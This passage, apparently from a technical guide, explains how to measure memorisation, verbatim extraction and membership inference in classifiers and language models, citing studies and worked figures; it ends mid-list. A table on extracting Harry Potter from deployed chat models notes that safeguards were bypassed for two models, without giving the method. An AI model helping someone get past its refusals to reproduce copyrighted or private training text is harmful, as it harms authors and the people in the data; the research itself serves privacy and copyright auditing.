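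A substitute for retraining is good enough for listing images to inspect. When Ravikumar and colleagues gave 1% of CIFAR-100's training images wrong labels, the summed loss ranked a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 98.9% of the time. Measuring how strongly a network memorises a particular image still requires retraining.

### One pool of networks for several measurements

The cost of retraining is easier to justify if the networks serve more than one purpose. An evaluator who keeps a record of which examples each network saw, and of its outputs on all training and test examples, can use the same pool for the following:

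| Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Memorisation of a training example | Accuracy on it with and without it in training |
| Influence on a test example | Accuracy on the test example with and without the training example |
| Difficulty of a training example | Accuracy on it among networks that did not see it |
| Membership inference | Output of the network under test against outputs of pool networks that did and did not see the record |
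| Variation between training runs | Test accuracy of the networks in the pool (includes the effect of different subsets) |

The same design works for text, with documents in place of images. *Datamodels* (2022) goes further by fitting a formula that takes the list of training examples a network saw and predicts the network's output on one chosen example.

The evaluator should store the probability each network gives to the recorded label, not just whether the answer was right. The portrait from the first section has a memorisation score of zero because the network labels it correctly whether or not it trained on it, but the stored probabilities would show the difference in confidence between the two cases. For the invented classifier, 2,000 networks and 60,000 images produce 120 million probabilities, which fit in about half a gigabyte.

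The share of data in each subset has to suit everything the networks are used for. With 2,000 networks, subsets of 50% give equal numbers trained with and without each example, which lowers the largest possible standard error from 0.024 to 0.022. However, the networks are then less like one trained on all the data.

Reusing the pool also creates a risk of selection bias. If the evaluator picks the 500 images with the highest scores and reports their average, that average will be too high because some of the images were selected by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by picking the images with half of the networks and computing their scores with the other half. Feldman and Zhang checked their pairs in a similar way, by repeating the selection on CIFAR-100 with two separate sets of 2,000 networks. They found 1,095 pairs with one set and 1,062 with the other, and about 82% of the pairs found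 with each set were also found with the other.

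## Measuring what language models can reproduce word for word

Researchers usually measure memorisation in a large language model by checking which training passages one finished model can reproduce, because scoring each passage by training the model hundreds of times would be too expensive. Getting a model to output a training passage is called extraction. It is harmful in itself if the passage is private or under copyright, and it is evidence of memorisation unless the model could have produced the text without training on it.

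### The standard test

The usual test has four steps:

1. Take 100 tokens of training text and split them into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50.
2. Give the model the prefix.
3. Let it continue by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.
4. Count a success if the next 50 tokens match the suffix exactly.

The extraction rate is the share of passages that a model reproduces word for word. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) ran a 32-token version of the test on 20 open models from six families. Within a family, larger models had higher rates. But size alone is a poor guide to how much a model will reproduce, because rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and the first OLMo models had the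 lowest.

The test undercounts memorised text in two ways. Greedy decoding gives a single continuation, but most people use models with random sampling, which can produce the training text when greedy decoding does not. The test also counts a continuation as a failure if it differs from the original by one comma.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both problems, using a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B differs slightly from the book, so the passage fails the standard test. Yet with ordinary sampling, the model outputs the exact text with a probability of 0.143, or about one time in seven.

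### Extraction as a probability

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability that the model produces the suffix s₁, …, s_T after the prefix:

p = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s_T | prefix, s₁, …, s_T₋₁)

An evaluator can find the probability that a model will reproduce a passage without sampling, by feeding it the whole passage once and recording the probability of each true token. Most studies assume top-40 sampling, in which the program picks each token at random from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities.

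A common rule counts a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a 50-token passage meets it only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.001^(1/50), or about 0.87. Even if every other token has probability 1, at most three can have a probability as low as 0.1.

The formula covers only exact copies. To include near-exact copies, the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of all continuations within, say, five token edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. In the *Gatsby* example, three continuations that nearly or exactly match the book have a combined probability of 0.358.

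There are too many near-exact continuations to score them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token continuation gives more than 10¹² possibilities. The evaluator could instead sample continuations and count how many come close. If the model produces a near-exact continuation with probability 0.01, the evaluator needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. According to Cooper and colleagues, a reliable estimate requires 100,000 samples per passage when the probability is 0.001.

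To reduce computation, they use a form of beam search. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each by its 40 most probable next tokens. At the last step, it keeps all 800 results, selects those within five edits of the original and adds up their exact probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of a near-exact continuation, because every continuation counted qualifies but the search may miss others. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the lower bound is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

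These are the extraction rates for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test finds less than a quarter of what the broadest one finds. The difference can be larger for individual passages. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed the 0.001 threshold only when near-exact copies counted. In 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's top 40. In one case, the near-exact probability was 0.777, and the only difference from the exact text was a space after a dash.

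### Whole books

A model can have a low average extraction rate and still have memorised a whole book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book about 10 characters at a time and computed the probability of the second half of each window (the suffix) given the first. *Coverage* is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

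On randomly chosen Books3 passages, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6%. But its coverage of George Orwell's *1984* was almost complete. The contrast between two other books is just as large:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
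| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even for Llama 3.1 70B. Half of the 200 books were chosen deliberately, many for their popularity, so the sample probably overstates how common the *Harry Potter* pattern is.

Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. Low coverage with short prefixes is therefore weak evidence that a book is absent from a model's weights.

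The test supplies the true text before every suffix, so high coverage alone does not show that someone could extract the full text of a book. In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues checked this for *Harry Potter* by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and letting it continue from its own output. The model used beam search, and the program added chapter headings. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

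### Deployed models

Companies usually hide the token probabilities of their chat models, and the models tend to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore measured long copied stretches in the output. They supplied the opening of a book, repeatedly asked the model to continue it, and compared the result with the original. Their program joined matching stretches separated by a few words, then discarded any stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. *Near-verbatim recall* is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book.

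In August and September 2025, they got these results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table should not be read as a ranking, because each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects the refusal and may be a poor measure of what its weights contain. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Most attempts on the eleven books under copyright recovered at most 10% of the text, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two of them almost entirely. The figures may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced these.

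### Recall or good guessing?

A model can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" correctly without memorising any particular document. Chat models will also repeat almost any text on request, whether or not they trained on it. Reproducing a text is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the model is more likely to reproduce it than similar text outside the training data.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reproduces text it has not memorised. They gave OLMo 2 32B 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from pages dated after training ended. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could be due to guessing. With 50-token suffixes, the rates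 fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only control passage it reproduced turned out to have been in the training data.

The comparison can also set the threshold. Score N control passages that the model has not seen, then compute for each candidate

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 control passages score at least as high as the candidate, the candidate's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Calling a passage memorised only when its p-value is at most 0.01 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1%, as long as the controls differ from the candidates only in being absent from the training data.

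A strict version of this test on the Wikipedia passages required a probability of 0.95 for 10-token suffixes but only 0.0000089 for 50-token ones. The usual threshold of 0.001 is therefore much too low for short suffixes and higher than necessary for long ones.

The weak point is that the controls are newer than the candidates, as in the membership tests based on Wikipedia dates. If newer text is harder to predict, the test will underestimate the false-positive rate. This matters less for 50-token suffixes, which are hard to guess whether the text is old or new.

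For books, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the control and took its highest-scoring passage as the threshold. They first removed quotations, because *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes a poem by Edgar Allan Poe that was surely in the training data. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage can exceed them and still be impossible to extract in practice, because at a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

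Memorisation and extraction should therefore be reported separately. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% counting near-exact copies. The 68.5% figure relies on a single control book, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

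*Counterfactual memorisation*, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2023, adapts the memorisation score for classifiers to text. It replaces label accuracy with a measure of how well a model predicts a passage, such as the share of tokens it gets right. The score is the difference between models trained with the passage and models trained without it, so if both predict 90% of the tokens, the score is zero. Both sets of models are tested on the same text, which avoids the problem of finding a closely matched control passage, but the method requires retraining.

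Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. It calls a suffix s memorised after its prefix if

P(s | prefix) > m and P(s | prefix) / P(s) > n

P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after thousands of random prefixes from the training data. Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.3 after "The murder was committed by" and an average of 0.1 after random prefixes. The ratio of these probabilities is only 3, so the name is common. For a rare name with the same 0.3 but an average of 0.0001, the ratio would be 3,000.

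In tests on Llama and OPT models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names of people, places and organisations. Even among 50-token passages whose exact text occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

That seems to contradict the near-zero false-positive rate for 50-token suffixes on Wikipedia because the two tests treat common text differently. A model can recite a standard software licence only because it trained on copies of it, so a test that compares against unseen text would count the licence as memorised. The prior-aware score may not, because the licence follows many different prefixes. The right answer depends on whether the evaluator cares about memorisation of the text itself or of its link to one document.

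The ratio can also be high for text the model has not memorised. For example, the numbers from 51 to 60 are unlikely after a random prefix but easy to predict after a list from 1 to 50, so their ratio is high even though the model only had to count. Tiwari and colleagues reduce this risk by setting n to the average ratio for sequences known to be easy, but they say this doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. In a check on 50 passages with small retrained models, the correlation between the ratio and counterfactual memorisation was 0.71, which is high enough to pick out passages for closer inspection.

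### Canaries and exposure

A developer who controls the training data can remove the doubt about matching by planting canaries. Suppose the developer adds the sentence "The door code is 482913", with the six digits drawn at random. Every code was equally likely to be drawn, so the other 999,999 are perfect controls.

After training, the developer computes the probability of the sentence with each possible code and ranks them. *Exposure*, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, is

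exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

| Rank among 1,000,000 codes | Exposure in bits | Chance of ranking this high without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 13.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the codes in the model's order. At rank 100, the attacker would find the code on the hundredth try, compared with an average of half a million tries in random order. Exposure can therefore reveal a leak long before the model would output the code by itself. A canary that the model has not learned still scores about 1.4 bits on average, so small positive values are not evidence of memorisation.

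For longer secrets there are too many alternatives to rank, and the evaluator has to use a random sample. Ranking against 9,999 alternatives cannot give an exposure above 13.3 bits. Exposure also describes only the kind of canary planted, and real records may be easier or harder to memorise than random digits. (A later section uses canaries to put a lower bound on ε in differential privacy.)

### How much fits into a model

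Random data can also show how much a model can store in total. A sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and other sequences provide no information about it. If a trained model gives the sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, someone with the model can encode it in 100 bits, so the model stores the other 604. Adding up the stored bits for every training sequence gives the total. As the training set grows, the total rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

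Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter this way in GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Other experiments give different figures:

- Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits from synthetic facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for transformers that learned random labels.
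- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra weights used in fine-tuning. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignores sequences that the adapter has only partly learned.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the model, the data and the length of training, but it is still useful for estimating rough limits. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. If it was trained on 500 billion tokens, that is about 0.06 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised most of its data.

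Such a limit does not show whether a model has memorised any particular document. Storing a book of 100,000 tokens would take at most 1.6 million bits, at 16 bits per token. A model with 70 billion parameters would have room for about 250 billion bits, over 150,000 times as many.

### Hubble: planting texts at random

Researchers studying existing models cannot easily tell why a model memorised one passage and not another, since a repeated passage may also be simpler or more famous. The *Hubble* models avoid this problem because their developers randomly chose how many times each test text would appear in the training data. The texts included book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions, and each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for smaller datasets. The developers deleted matching documents from the ordinary training data so that these counts would be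 accurate, and inserted the copies between the remaining documents.

The eight main models cover every combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion training tokens, and training data with or without the inserted texts. Even in the smaller corpus, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the tokens. The developers also trained three models with one type of insertion each (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each behaved like the main model on its own type, so the types seem to have interfered little with one another.

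Diluting the inserted texts in more training data and inserting them earlier both reduced memorisation. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion in nearly all tests. When the developers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained them. Inserting them during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run.

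Dilution reduces memorisation only if the number of copies stays fixed while the corpus grows. A famous book may have more copies, excerpts and quotations in a larger collection of web pages. This could be one reason Llama 3.1 70B memorised whole books despite training on about 15 trillion tokens.

Whether a model counts as having memorised a text can depend on the metric, so honest experts could give a court different answers. For Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss than for passages with none, but exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies.

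The way of asking matters just as much for personal data. The same model could fill in missing details with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies when given most of a biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. In another test, models given a chat user's username did barely better than chance at picking the right personality description from ten. When they were given the description and had to pick from ten usernames, the best result was 34%, compared with 10% for guessing, on chats with 64 copies. One failed prompt therefore does not show that the information is absent.

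Random assignment also provides clean sets for testing membership inference, because members (texts with at least one copy) and non-members (texts with none) do not differ systematically in date, topic or style. For little-known books, the largest model's loss separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.54 after one copy, 0.73 after 16 and 0.996 after 64.

### Leaked test questions

Benchmark questions in the training data can raise a model's score without making the model more capable. In *Hubble*, a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on the benchmarks PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA for models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on questions with no copies in the training data mostly stayed the same, with small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, and a drop on WinoGrande, which tests understanding of pronouns.

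The memorised answers also depended on the format of the questions. The more copies of the multiple-choice WinoGrande questions the model trained on, the less accurately it answered the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Training on reworded MMLU questions did not help it answer the originals. But models trained on reworded biographies could still reveal the personal details.

The effect of leaked questions on a published score depends on their share of the test. If a model gets 60% of new questions right and 90% of leaked ones, and a fifth of the test has leaked, its score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

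### Choosing a metric by purpose

*Copyright.* The unit is a particular work, so an average over the training set will not do.

1. Compute coverage of the work with a sliding window, using short and long prefixes.
2. Set the threshold with comparable text that the model cannot have seen, after removing quotations from older sources.
3. Report separately how much of the work somebody could obtain within a stated number of attempts, including near-exact copies.
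4. If the model hides its probabilities, measure long copied stretches and say whether the test had to bypass safeguards.

Some personal data, such as telephone numbers, is too short to test with a 50-token match. A telephone number is only a few tokens long, so a single correct answer may also be a guess.

1. Before training, plant random canaries in the same format as the sensitive data, with different numbers of copies, and measure their exposure.
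2. For real records, prompt with what an attacker would plausibly know, and vary the wording and direction of the question.
3. Compare the success rate with that for similar people who are not in the training data.
4. When fine-tuning on private data, repeat the test after every pass through the data. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found that word-for-word memorisation often rose sharply before the model reached its best validation results. The share of matching four- to six-token phrases gave an earlier warning, and stopping when it reached about 20% reduced memorisation at little cost in performance.

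*Test contamination.* What matters is the change in accuracy, and a model can gain from a leaked question that it cannot recite.

1. A developer can insert a random half of a new test into the training data of a trial model and compare accuracy on the two halves.
2. For a finished model, write fresh questions and compare the two scores, as *Benchmark Inflation* does.
3. Repeat the public questions in another format, and give the same new format to the fresh questions, since a change of format can make any question harder.

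## Testing for privacy leaks with membership inference

A model can reveal that a record was in its training data even if nobody can get it to reproduce the record. Membership inference tests for this kind of leak. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's X-ray, and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it.

### A game with a coin flip

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set out the test as a game:

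1. The evaluator draws a training set and trains a model on it.
2. The evaluator tosses a coin. On heads, they pick a random record from the training set (a member). On tails, they pick a new record from the same source (a non-member).
3. The attacker gets the record and its label, can query the model, and can draw other records from the same source.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

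Over many rounds, the *true positive rate* is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. Most attacks compute a score for each record and label as members all records that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

In a second version of the game, the evaluator fixes one record and tosses the coin to decide whether to train with it. This measures how reliably an attacker can identify one particular person's record, and the result can be very different from that of the first version, which measures how many members an attacker can identify.

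### Why a low loss is weak evidence

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest attack predicts that every record with a loss below some threshold was in the training set. But some records have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

Suppose networks give an ordinary picture of a truck a 99.9% probability of "truck" whether or not they trained on it. They give a picture of a frog mislabelled "truck" a 99% probability of "truck" if they trained on it and 1% if they did not. The truck's loss is 0.001 in both cases, while the frog's is 0.01 if it was in the training set and 4.6 if it was not. Any loss threshold high enough to identify the frog as a member of the training set also wrongly labels every easy truck outside the set as a member.

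Carlini and colleagues tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. Its predictions were correct 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members. For the 1% with the highest loss, all of its non-member predictions were correct, so the attack is useful for ruling out membership but not for establishing it.

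The attacker therefore needs to know whether the loss is unusually low for this particular record. To find out, the attacker trains reference models with and without the record and compares their losses on it with the target model's. A single pool of networks trained on random subsets of the data, like the one used for memorisation scores, can supply the reference models for every record.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

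Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, works as follows:

1. Train reference models on random halves of the available data, so that about half of them saw any given record.
2. Record the probability p that each gives to the record's label, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that saw the record (mean μ_in, standard deviation σ_in) and another to the rest (μ_out, σ_out).
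4. Compute φ for the model under test and take the ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the normal curve at φ. A ratio of 12 means that the observed value is 12 times as likely if the model trained on the record. The attacker accuses every record whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

Networks label the portrait from the first section with 99% confidence if they trained on it and 97% if they did not, which correspond to 4.6 and 3.5 on the φ scale. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the model under test has 99% confidence, the ratio is about 12. To accuse wrongly only once in a thousand times, the attacker would have to require a confidence above 99.3%, which a model trained on the portrait reaches about 20% of the time.

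Converting probabilities to φ helps because φ roughly follows a normal distribution, whereas the probabilities bunch up near 1. The attacker can then use the normal curve to estimate the probability of events rarer than any the reference models produced. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found 0.0% of members. Giving each image its own threshold raised this to 1.7%. Converting to φ then raised it to 1.9%, and fitting the normal curves raised it to 5.6%. It reached 8.4% when the attacker also queried mirrored and shifted copies of each image, because the network had trained on such copies.

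An *offline* version uses only reference models that did not see the record, and measures how unusually high the target model's φ is compared with theirs. It is more practical because the attacker can train the reference models before knowing which records to test. It found 7.1% of the training records.

A real attacker may not know how the model was trained. When Carlini and colleagues attacked one publicly available network using reference models of a different size, the share of members found fell only from 5% to 4%. Reference models whose training data did not overlap with the target's worked equally well, but training them on data from a different source weakened the attack.

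### Attacks that need fewer reference models

The reported LiRA results for CIFAR-10 used 256 reference models. More than 64 brought little benefit, but with only a few the attack deteriorated quickly, because a handful of values is not enough to fit a normal curve. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a cheaper attack called RMIA. It needs only the average probability p̄ that reference models give to the record's label, and compares the record x with many random records z from the same source:

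score(x) = share of records z for which [p(x) / p̄(x)] / [p(z) / p̄(z)] ≥ γ

A model trained on the mislabelled frog gives it p = 0.99. The average over reference models, half of which were trained on the frog, is 0.50, so the first ratio is 1.98. The same ratio for the easy truck is 1.00. If the frog's ratio is at least as high as those of 9,995 out of 10,000 random records, its score with γ = 1 is 0.9995. Labelling only records that score at least 0.999 as members should give a false positive rate of about 0.1%. With one or two reference models, RMIA identified two to four times as many members at low false positive rates as earlier attacks did.

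RMIA counts a narrow win over a random record the same as an overwhelming one. It also ignores a clue that LiRA uses, which is that confidence in a record varies less among models that trained on it. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, combined the two methods. Their attack, PL-MIA, compares LiRA's ratio for the record with the ratios for random records and gives more weight to large differences. These are the shares of members found at a false positive rate of 0.01%, using 254 reference models:

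| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 3.27% | 11.60% | 4.78% |
| RMIA | 4.35% | 12.66% | 6.83% |
| PL-MIA | 4.45% | 16.81% | 7.12% |

Each figure is an average over ten target models. PL-MIA's lead over RMIA is clearly larger than chance only on CIFAR-100.

Other researchers try to do without reference models. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, replaced them with neighbours, which are similar images that the target model did not train on. They took these from the test set or made them with an image generator, and compared the target's confidence in the record with its confidence in the neighbours. The neighbours must be similar enough to be about as hard for the model as the record, but if they are too similar, a model that memorised the record will be unusually confident about them too.

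Rita and colleagues report that this closes much of the gap to attacks that use reference models. However, their result for the generated neighbours is the best of 36 generator settings, and an outside attacker could not tell which setting was best. A variant did better still by scoring the neighbours on an early version of the model, saved before it had memorised much, but usually only the developer has such a version.

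### Why average success misleads

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a membership inference attack. An attack that flags 100 of 10,000 members and 1 of 10,000 non-members as members classifies 100 members and 9,999 non-members correctly, so its accuracy is 10,099 / 20,000, or 50.5%. This is close to random guessing, yet 99% of the examples it flags are members. Another attack flags 6,000 of the members and 4,000 of the non-members. Its accuracy is 60%, but 40% of the examples it flags are non-members, so a flag doesn't establish that any particular example was a member.

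Carlini and colleagues found the same reversal in published attacks. On CIFAR-10, the loss attack had an accuracy of 59.4% and found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An older attack that flags only unusual images as members had an accuracy of 53.5% and found 2.2% of members at that rate. AUC has the same weakness because more than half of it usually comes from false positive rates above 50%, where a positive result is weak evidence of membership.

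They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve of true positive rate against false positive rate on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, all false positive rates below 0.1% fall within the first thousandth of the width. Logarithmic axes give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%.

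Measuring a low false positive rate requires many non-members. At a rate of 0.1%, an attack wrongly classifies 25 of 25,000 non-members as members, but only one of 1,000. In Niu and colleagues' CIFAR tests, a rate of 0.01% allows at most three such errors.

The share of flagged records that are members also depends on how common members are. In the first example, half the records were members. If only 1% of a million records were members, the same attack would flag 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half the flagged records would be non-members. The true and false positive rates would not change, which is a good reason to report them.

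The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor substitute for running an attack. Carlini and colleagues found two networks with the same gap, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. A model's owner could monitor this ratio with little computation, but it doesn't show which records are at risk.

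### Testing the most exposed records

Even at a low false positive rate, the true positive rate is an average over members, so it can hide a leak that affects only a few of them. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a program that outputs whether one particular person's record is in its training data and reveals nothing else. On a test with 50,000 records, the best attack beats guessing by 1 record in 50,000, so the program passes even though that person has no privacy.

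Real networks also leak more about some training images than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a random half of the images. LiRA identified 4% of members overall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed image, it detected membership in 99.9% of the networks trained on that image, with false positives in at most 0.1% of the other networks. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

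Few evaluators can train 20,000 networks, so Aerni and colleagues recommend using canaries that imitate the most exposed records. They gave 500 images random wrong labels and included each in the training data of a random half of 64 networks. This yields 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 non-members wrongly identified as members. The attack did almost as well on these canaries as on the single most exposed image. On the 500 most exposed natural images, it detected only 63% of members, because exposure drops steeply after the first few images.

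The canaries should have little in common. A network that trains on hundreds of pictures of boats on land will learn to recognise boats on land, and no single picture will be unusual any more.

A carefully checked dataset may contain nothing as odd as a mislabelled canary, which is a reason to report both figures. The rate over all members estimates how many people are exposed, and the canary rate estimates how badly an unlucky person could be exposed.

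Averages can also hide differences between groups. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in attack success between the most and least exposed classes of handwritten digits. When the attack used one threshold for all images, the gap was 2.5 points for ordinary training and 2.6 for training with differential privacy, so the protection seemed to make exposure slightly less equal. With a separate threshold for each image, the gaps were 4.9 and 3.5 points, so the protection seemed to make exposure more equal.

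### Defences that passed a weak test

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences without a mathematical guarantee. They first ran standard LiRA on ordinary images, then attacked canaries chosen for each defence, adapting the attack where LiRA did not suit the defence. The table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. DP-SGD, the standard method of training with differential privacy, limits each example's influence on every training step and adds noise.

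| Defence | Usual test | Adapted test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising the reported confidence (HAMP) | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| Keeping the training loss from falling too low (RelaxLoss) | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| Learning from networks that did not see the record (SELENA) | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Training most layers without labels (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Training on synthetic images (DFKD) | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
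| DP-SGD, tuned for 88% accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

HAMP replaces the real confidences with random ones in the same order, which removes the signal LiRA uses. Aerni and colleagues ignored the confidences and checked whether the network correctly labelled 18 mirrored and shifted copies of the image.

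SELENA trains its final network on the predictions of other networks, using for each image only networks that did not train on it. Its designers proved that the predictions for an image leak nothing about that image's membership. But one of those networks may have trained on a mislabelled near-duplicate of the image and pass on the wrong label. The attack found 13.8% of the mislabelled canaries when they were used alone, and 52.7% when each had a near-duplicate. The second figure is about as high as it could be, because the duplicate was in the training data only half the time.

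DFKD looked the most private of the five methods in the usual test, but it was the second least private in the adapted one. Its final network is trained without real images, but it learns from a network that was trained on them.

DP-SGD did best at similar accuracy, but its formal guarantee was worthless with these settings because ε was above 3,000 in one case and above 10⁸ in the other. The evidence for its low leakage therefore comes only from attacks, as it did for the defences that failed, and nobody yet knows of an attack on the finished model that is tailored to DP-SGD. When DP-SGD was pushed to nearly 92% accuracy, it leaked 63.2%. All these results come from CIFAR-10.

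### Language models and the wrong non-members

LiRA also works on text, at least on a small scale. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes over half of a set of one million sentences, and used 256 reference models. The attack found 1.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with an accuracy of 65.6%. This is an easy case, because the model trained on each member sentence 20 times. In *Hubble*, where random assignment gives clean test sets, the largest model's loss barely distinguished little-known books it had trained on once from books it had not trained on.

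People outside a large company cannot retrain its model hundreds of times, so most tests of such models use no reference models. The main design error in these tests is using documents newer than the model as non-members. A model usually predicts older text better because its training data includes other documents from the same period that mention the same people and events. An attack based on loss can therefore tell old text from new without detecting membership. On one such test set, a word-count classifier built by Das and colleagues identified more than twice as many members as the best published attack, without querying a model.

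An evaluator can check for the problem before running any attack:

1. Train a classifier on the text alone, such as its word counts and dates, with part of the members and non-members.
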